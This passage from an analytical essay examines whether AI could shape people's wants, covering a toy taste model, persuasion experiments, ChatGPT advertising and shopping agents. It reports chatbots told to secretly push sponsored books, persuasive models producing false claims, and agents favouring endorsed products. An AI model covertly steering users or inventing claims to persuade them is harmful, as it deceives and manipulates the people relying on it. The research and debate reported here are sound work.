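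People could still vote, but Duvenaud expects competition between countries to leave governments little choice. Voters could elect a candidate who promised to keep people in charge and find that she had no workable way to slow automation. Protest would be their remaining option. He expects many people without jobs to become more or less full-time activists, because pressing the government for larger payments would be their only way to get ahead. Wiblin pointed out that this sounds like more political power, since people would have more time, and AI to help them. Duvenaud said this is why governments would crack down. They can tolerate protest today partly because most people have jobs to go to, and they have to let people move about freely because the economy needs them at work.

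This is a conjecture about how governments would behave, and a rich state might find it cheaper to pay the protesters. But it shows the problem with treating manipulation as the main danger. If people had no money worth having and no way to obstruct anyone, firms would not advertise to them and politicians would not flatter them. Their tastes might be more their own than anyone's are today, by Frankfurt's test or Christman's, but no firm or government would have a reason to act on those tastes.

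Spending on persuasion could fall because AI had made people easy to persuade, or because people's choices no longer mattered. It could also fall because firms had learned that most of their commercials didn't work. A fall in advertising budgets would not be enough to show which of these had happened.

### Whether Hayek's concession now applies

Hayek conceded that Galbraith would have a point if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, but he thought that no producer could. AI systems might make this possible, because they can tailor a message to one person and adjust it as she responds, and because one assistant might come to handle her dealings with every seller.

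The taste model makes it easier to see how much each of these would matter. In the model, a woman's taste settles at a point between her own liking, at 0, and a seller's target, at 100. The result depends on how strongly her own taste reasserts itself (h) and how strongly the seller pulls (a). With h = 0.20 and a = 0.05 she settled at 20. Now let a = 0.20 and h = 0.05:

x = (0.05 × 0 + 0.20 × 100) / (0.05 + 0.20) = 80

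She moves to 20 in the first period, then to 35, then to about 46, and eventually to 80. If the seller stops, half the effect wears off in about 14 periods, compared with about 3 under the old figures. Smaller changes give results in between.

| What is different | Where her taste settles |
|---|---|
| Original figures (h = 0.20, a = 0.05) | 20 |
| Seller pulls four times as hard (a = 0.20) | 50 |
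| Her own taste is a quarter as strong (h = 0.05) | 50 |
| Both changes | 80 |
| Both changes, and friends whom no seller has targeted (a pull of 0.25 towards 0) | 40 |
| Both changes, and a rival who pulls equally hard the other way | 0 |

None of these numbers comes from data. Their use is to show what would have to be true in the world for someone to end up at 80 and stay there:

1. The seller would need four times the pull, and would have to keep it up. A message that works well the first time and then loses its effect as people get used to it would not be enough.
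2. Her own taste would have to correct her much less than it does now. This is unlikely for coffee, because bitter coffee tastes bitter every morning. It is more likely for news, insurance or medical advice, where she may never find out that the advice was bad.
3. No rival of similar strength could be reaching her.
4. Her friends would have to be hearing much the same thing as she does, or she would have to be talking to them much less. Sahoo's worry about chatbots that replace friends belongs here.
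5. The seller would have to choose the target without regard to what she wants.

Personal targeting is mainly relevant to the first of these conditions, though it could also work against the last. A system that knows her well enough to manipulate her also knows what she would like. If it uses that knowledge to find things she would like, it is aiming at her own taste, and she stays at 0 however strong its pull. The advertising industry says personalised advertising does this. As with the advertisers who bid for people's attention, a purchase alone doesn't show whether the product suited her or she was easy to persuade.

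A single assistant would do more damage to Hayek's argument, which relied on producers' efforts being uncoordinated. If a consumer asks one assistant what to buy, producers compete for a place in its recommendations instead of competing for her directly, and whoever controls the assistant decides between them. Hayek could still be right that no producer determines what she wants, but the assistant's owner could come close to doing so. He did not consider this case, because in 1961 no shop or newspaper advised its customers on everything.

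An assistant could also be the best protection she has ever had. It could read the small print, remember that she disliked the last machine, and ignore every commercial. If it pulled her towards her own taste as hard as the seller pulled her away from it, she would settle at about 44 instead of 80. Duvenaud calls faithful AI advisers the biggest reason for hope. But he doubts that people will be allowed to have them, since a government might not permit AI systems that help citizens organise against it, and the public might get what he calls "hobbled civilian versions".

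Competition between assistants would help, but less than the 0 at the bottom of the table suggests. Suppose she has a mild preference of her own, at 30, and two rival assistants pull her in opposite directions. Under the old figures, she settled at 20 when the rivals were evenly matched, and would settle at 18 if the one pulling away from her preference pulled 10% harder. Under the new figures, she settles at about 3 when they are evenly matched, and the same 10% advantage moves her to about −1, on the opposite side of the scale from her own preference. When both rivals pull this strongly, a small difference in their budget or skill affects where she settles more than her own preference does.

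Most people who buy things with the help of an AI system still see shops, search results, reviews and what their neighbours have, so the third condition does not hold for them and Hayek's answer to Galbraith stands for ordinary shopping. His answer is weaker for people who could consult other sources but don't, like the students in Beijing, who consulted them only once they were paid to. Experiments can test whether AI can pull four times as hard. Whether one assistant ends up between each buyer and all the sellers, and whose target it works towards, depends much more on who owns it and who pays for it.

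## What experiments show about AI's influence on opinions and purchases

A short conversation with an AI system can move people's opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, and recent systems have done this better than trained human persuaders. Most of the effect disappears within a year. These experiments mainly measure how strongly an AI system can influence people's preferences, which is only one of the things that would have to change before a seller could keep people wanting what he chose.

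Earlier AI systems had no such advantage. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, Huang and Wang combined 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 people and found that AI and human communicators had about the same influence on attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing people's intentions. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant that suggested messages to people arguing about divisive subjects online. The people had better conversations and became more willing to let opponents speak, but their policy positions did not change. The assistant was not meant to persuade anyone, so the result mainly shows that AI can take part in an argument without changing people's views.

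### Political conversations

In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found in three experiments with 4,829 people that AI-written messages could change attitudes, even to policies as divisive as a ban on assault weapons.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran much larger experiments that used conversations as well as messages. They collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. The researchers instructed each model to persuade the person of a particular position, then compared people's agreement with that position, on a 100-point scale, with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average version of the AI moved people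 9.4 points toward its position.

AI might be more persuasive than older media because it can respond to what a person says and tailor its message to them. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and the gain was 52% with the larger GPT-4.5. Tailoring helped very little. Researchers gave models people's initial opinions and reasons, and trained some models on details such as age and political party, but these methods added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point.

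*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two American studies in which neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two teams' results agree on tailoring but differ on conversation, perhaps because a smaller study can easily miss a difference of three points. Neither team's results support the popular fear that AI will persuade people by knowing their individual weaknesses.

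The most effective approach was to give people a lot of facts. Models told to do this moved people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions, apparently because models that have to keep producing facts run out of true ones. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

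This is a change of belief, much like the influence Lippmann feared from the people who supply voters' pictures of the world. Someone who hears that a policy would save money may come to support it without any change in what she wants.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment with over 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated Donald Trump and Kamala Harris out of 100, then talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that supported one of them. Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him, and Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards her. The effects were weaker a month later but still present. The conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote.

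The same researchers ran the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, and the chatbots moved people by roughly ten points. Americans had already heard a great deal about both candidates, which may explain the difference. The American result looks large beside the average effect of zero that Kalla and Broockman found for campaign calls and visits, but they measured votes. They also found that older forms of contact can appear to work when researchers measure the effect immediately. For voters who already know the candidates, this evidence fits the continuation view fairly well.

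### AI against trained persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by giving AI and human persuaders the same task. Their four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people discussed British policies by text for about 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

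The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The researchers also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues and paid each of them for about eight hours of research. Later, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Another group was made up of professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

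| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at a debater's pace, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness, and the total number was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims. People were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought their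 partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

The contest favoured fast writers. The researchers stopped everyone from pasting text, to keep AI-written answers out of the human conversations, but a real campaign can give its staff prepared answers. The result is therefore good evidence about typed conversations between strangers, but weaker evidence about conversations with a doorstep campaigner or a trusted friend.

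For the new-loss view, the size of AI's lead matters less than the fact that AI needed no human persuaders, who might have refused to argue for something they found disgusting. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that organisations could use AI to replace their professional persuaders in text campaigns. They add that even if every campaign had equal access to the best systems, the companies that build them could decide which positions the systems would argue for.

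People may put up some resistance to persuasion by AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was instructed to persuade people of the view most economists hold on a subject they had got wrong. People who thought the model was politically biased were harder to persuade. But according to Hackenburg and colleagues' review of earlier work, simply telling people that a message came from AI has not been found to make it less persuasive.

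### How long the effects last

In September 2026, the researchers who had run the contests contacted the participants again. Of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 rated their attitudes a second time, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

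AI therefore still had a larger effect than people, but only about a seventh of its original effect remained. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, less than 0.02% would be left after ten months. The two studies used different people and models, so their results don't form a single curve, but together they suggest that most of the change wears off quickly and a small part stays. In terms of the taste model, people mostly drift back to their resting point, which itself moves slightly.

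A change of two points that lasts most of a year is small for one conversation. But many people talk to AI systems every day, and nobody can work out the effect of repeated conversations from the effect of one. In an invented example, a person has one conversation a month, each conversation shifts her position by 12 points, and 40% of the total shift survives to the next month. Her shift is 4.8 points just before the second conversation and 16.8 just after it, and in the long run it moves between 8 and 20. If later conversations add only 3 points each, because she has already heard the arguments, the shift eventually moves between 2 and 5. The first pattern would be a serious loss of independence, while the second would hardly be noticeable. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the subjects for future studies.

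### Getting people to act

Attitudes predicted behaviour poorly in these experiments. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked to British adults about eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, in two experiments with 14,779 participants. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and give their name and email address. People who had talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

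The AI strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most people to sign the petition. In the second experiment, telling the AI to give people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures. A strategy that let the model combine all the methods did best. Further analysis suggested this was because the conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but got signatures mostly from people who did.

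So the AI largely left people's wants unchanged and got them to act on those wants, as canvassers and charities have long tried to do. The researchers reviewed earlier petition experiments and found that AI's effects were comparable to those of other methods, including in-person canvassing, and often larger. They did not test AI against canvassers on the same petitions, and they note that signing a petition takes little effort.

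In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and asked how much of it they wanted to donate to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised donations by about 21 pence compared with the control group. A conversation with canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity raised them by less than 7 pence. When the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they donated, so there was no evidence that the AI had made people more generous in a lasting way.

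### Help that nobody thought of as persuasion

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers instructed the AI to persuade, but much of AI's influence may come from systems people use for other purposes. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist who studies persuasion, gave Science News the example of someone who asks a chatbot about dinner and learns that a dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

Writing assistants are a more serious case because people use them to state their opinions. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,501 British adults gave their views on political questions as a rating from 0 to 100, then as bullet points, and then as a full paragraph. An AI model wrote its own paragraph from only one of these. The researchers then asked the participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it expressed their opinion.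 They changed it only 23% of the time, and most of their changes were minor.

The writers edited less than 30% of the paragraphs, whichever version of their opinion the model had received. When the model had only a rating of how strongly someone agreed with a policy, it had to supply the reasons itself. Most writers accepted reasons they had not given. Some may have agreed with those reasons once they read them, and others may just have wanted to finish a paid task. Either way, the paragraph would mislead readers about how the writer had arrived at her opinion.

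This doesn't show that the writers' beliefs changed, but *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports growing experimental evidence that writing with AI can also change people's opinions afterwards. To study how this might happen, its researchers interviewed 19 people and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often read the AI's suggestions before working out what they thought, then developed the suggested ideas. They did not notice the influence and felt in full control because they could always edit the text. Bernays wanted his piano buyer to feel much the same. The interviews and session records do not measure how many people keep the ideas they adopt.

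Campaigns have long given supporters form letters to sign, but those supporters know the words are not their own. These writers did not notice where their ideas came from, which gives the new-loss view some support that the persuasion contests do not. People influence their culture partly by telling one another what they think. If a few AI models increasingly supply the reasons people give, opinions could stay the same while what people pass on to others changes. Neither study included a human ghostwriter, so people might accept another person's draft just as readily.

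### Advertising in ChatGPT

Commercial influence on AI conversations became a practical matter in January 2026, when OpenAI decided to introduce advertising in ChatGPT. According to *Advertising Will Change AI*, a post by dfewer that the Canadian technology-law clinic CIPPIC published that June, testing began in the United States on 9 February and reached Canada, Australia and New Zealand after 26 March. Adults see the advertisements on the free version and on Go, a cheap subscription, but not on more expensive subscriptions. Free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day, but Go subscribers can't.

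OpenAI says it labels the advertisements, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and does not let them influence those answers. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, found the same general pattern at other companies as of May 2026. Microsoft places advertisements below the answers in its Copilot assistant. Google shows them above, below and sometimes within its AI search summaries. Anthropic says its assistant, Claude, will have no advertisements. Qiu and Mei knew of no company that had publicly described an open auction for putting sponsored material into the text of an answer.

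This is still close to search advertising, and it fits the continuation view. Critics doubt that it will stay that way. dfewer points out that OpenAI has described its principles but not committed to keeping them, and that outsiders can't easily check whether answers are independent. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, argues that advertising gives companies a reason to make people emotionally dependent on chatbots and to collect intimate information about them. These are reasonable arguments about incentives, but they are not evidence that an advertiser has yet changed an answer.

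### When the assistant is also the seller

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what could happen if the separation broke down. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five AI models. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so without any promotion, people would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

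Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the change that a promotion makes to the chance that someone chooses a product:

influence = (chance with the promotion) − (chance without it)

The third column below applies this to Salvi and colleagues' results. The last column shows how accurately people identified the sponsored books, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Influence, in points | Identified the sponsored books |
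|---|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.4 | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 6.8 | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 41.2 | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.5 | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade secretly | 40.7% | 20.7 | 9.5% |

Replacing a search page with a chatbot did not significantly change sales of sponsored books, but instructing the chatbot to sell them had a very large effect. Warnings and labels, the usual protection against disguised advertising, reduced this effect by an amount that could have been due to chance. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but sales were more closely associated with describing the other books briefly or with reservations. Personal appeals were also associated with sales, although tailoring messages to individuals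 had hardly mattered in the political experiments.

Each time a chatbot searched the catalogue, it received the five books that best matched its query, one of them sponsored. It therefore usually chose among books that roughly fitted what the person had asked for, and did not have to make a thriller reader want a cookbook. This kind of influence is similar to getting customers to switch brands of soap.

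The experiment also found no effect on how much people wanted a book. After choosing, people could keep the book or take $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups, although Salvi and colleagues had expected the chatbots to increase sales. They conclude that the persuasion created real conviction, because people who had been through it valued their choice as much as the other participants did. A simpler explanation is that people cared little about the books. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet most people preferred a dollar, and in a pilot almost everyone took $2. Galbraith thought that persuasion works best on wants that are already weak, and people's desire for these books was very weak.

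Salvi and colleagues then disclosed the promoted books to all participants and let them choose again. In the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. In the search-page group, it fell by only about one point, which could have been chance. Aylsworth had predicted that people would reject a desire once they learned that someone had manipulated them into it for profit. Some did, but most kept the book. Because the ebook was free, they may have kept it without approving of how they came to choose it.

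Within one session, the chatbots influenced shoppers' choices much more than paid placement did. The experiment had no human bookseller for comparison, and a shop assistant on commission might also get a customer to take one suitable book over another. The result supports the new-loss view on a narrower point, because shoppers can learn to skip the advertisements at the top of a search page but cannot skip those that are part of the advice they asked for.

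### Designs that put payment inside the answer

Researchers have already proposed ways to do this openly. Qiu and Mei describe auctions in which advertisers bid to influence each successive piece of text a model writes, and others in which they bid for a place in one part of an answer. In *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025), a running-shoe company pays for its shoes to appear in an answer alongside better-known brands. A coding assistant might similarly recommend commercial software over a free alternative, and a scientific publisher might pay for its articles to receive more attention from an AI research tool.

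Wu and Bao want such systems to keep a record of which parts of an answer came from sponsors. They also want a minimum standard of quality:

U(answer with advertising) ≥ α × U(answer without advertising)

U measures how useful an answer is, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.9 and an honest answer scores 10, a sponsored one must score at least 9. The rule could work if U measured something advertisers couldn't influence, such as whether the shoes fell apart, but it would work badly if U came from users' ratings. Salvi and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with the chatbots, including those secretly steering them, than with the search page. Qiu and Mei cite other studies in which people often failed to notice advertisements woven into a chatbot's answers and found these answers at least as helpful as ones without advertisements.

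Wu and Bao also point out that a company may later train its model on people's reactions to sponsored answers. Without a record of which answers were sponsored, the model could keep favouring a product after the seller had stopped paying. In the taste model, a person drifts back towards her own taste when the advertising stops, but an assistant that still favoured the product would keep influencing her taste.

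Qiu and Mei divide the possible influence into four kinds: mentioning a product, framing information to favour it, directing people's actions, and shaping their preferences over the long term. They find that companies and researchers have concentrated on the first. The fourth matters most here, but evidence about it is scarce. Even a large effect on a single purchase may wear off.

### Assistants that do the buying

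AI agents that shop for people can also affect what they buy without changing what they want. Qiu and Mei report tests in which shopping agents favoured products in certain positions on the page and products the platform had endorsed. Sellers could gain market share by rewriting their product descriptions. Someone who asks for "a good kettle" may know exactly what she wants and still get the one whose seller best understands how her agent chooses.

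Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note on theoretical grounds that agents could search more widely than people do and make sellers compete harder, which would lower prices. But agents will also misjudge what their owners want. These mistakes do little damage to market prices if there are many buyers and their agents' mistakes are independent and not biased in one direction.

Suppose that 10,000 households each want 10 kilograms of coffee a year, and that each household's AI agent buys 2 kilograms too much or too little at random. Total purchases will typically differ from the 100,000 kilograms they want by about 200 kilograms, or 0.2%. But if the households all use the same model, and it buys 2 kilograms too much for each of them, they will buy 120,000 kilograms. Growers will then plant more coffee, even though no household chose to buy more.

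This would be a loss even if people's taste for coffee were entirely their own, because it would weaken the connection Kulveit and colleagues rely on between what people want and what farmers grow. Hadfield and Koh present no measurements, so the size of the problem is unknown. People might also notice the extra coffee in their cupboards and correct the agent, which would be harder with goods they buy only once.

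### Rival assistants and longer trials

In all of the persuasion and shopping experiments, each person talked to one persuader, and nobody argued the other side. Hayek's defence of consumers depended on sellers competing to influence them, so the most useful missing study would give people competing assistants. In the taste model, the effects of two evenly matched assistants largely cancel out, but when both push hard, a slight advantage for one can outweigh a person's own preference. An experiment could test this by giving one group an assistant that favours one seller, a second group an assistant that favours its rival, a third group both, and a fourth group an assistant that works only for them. The researchers would need to run the experiment for a year, remove the assistants, and then check some months later what people still wanted.

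Such a study would be expensive. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)²

where s is the standard deviation of people's ratings and d is the difference that researchers hope to detect. This gives them an 80% chance of finding it. If s is 25 points, which is an invented figure, they need about 2,450 people in each group to detect a lasting difference of two points, and about 9,800 to detect a difference of one. Asking people for their opinions beforehand would reduce these numbers, and people dropping out would raise them. About two thirds of those who had discussed policies with AI or human persuaders answered the later survey.

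The political studies and the petition study used paid participants, so they don't show how much of this persuasion people would tolerate unpaid. The researchers warn that people may not choose to spend ten minutes arguing with a chatbot about policy. This is less of a problem for shopping assistants, because people come to them for help.

ChatGPT's advertisements could let researchers study AI's influence in ordinary use. They reached the United States some weeks before they reached Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and free users in many other countries had none at the time. Researchers could compare what people in these countries bought and liked before and after the advertisements arrived, as Baker and George did with towns that got television early. A gap of a few weeks is probably too short to show any lasting change in taste. A comparison with countries that still have no advertisements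 would be more useful, but it will be possible only until advertisements reach those countries too.
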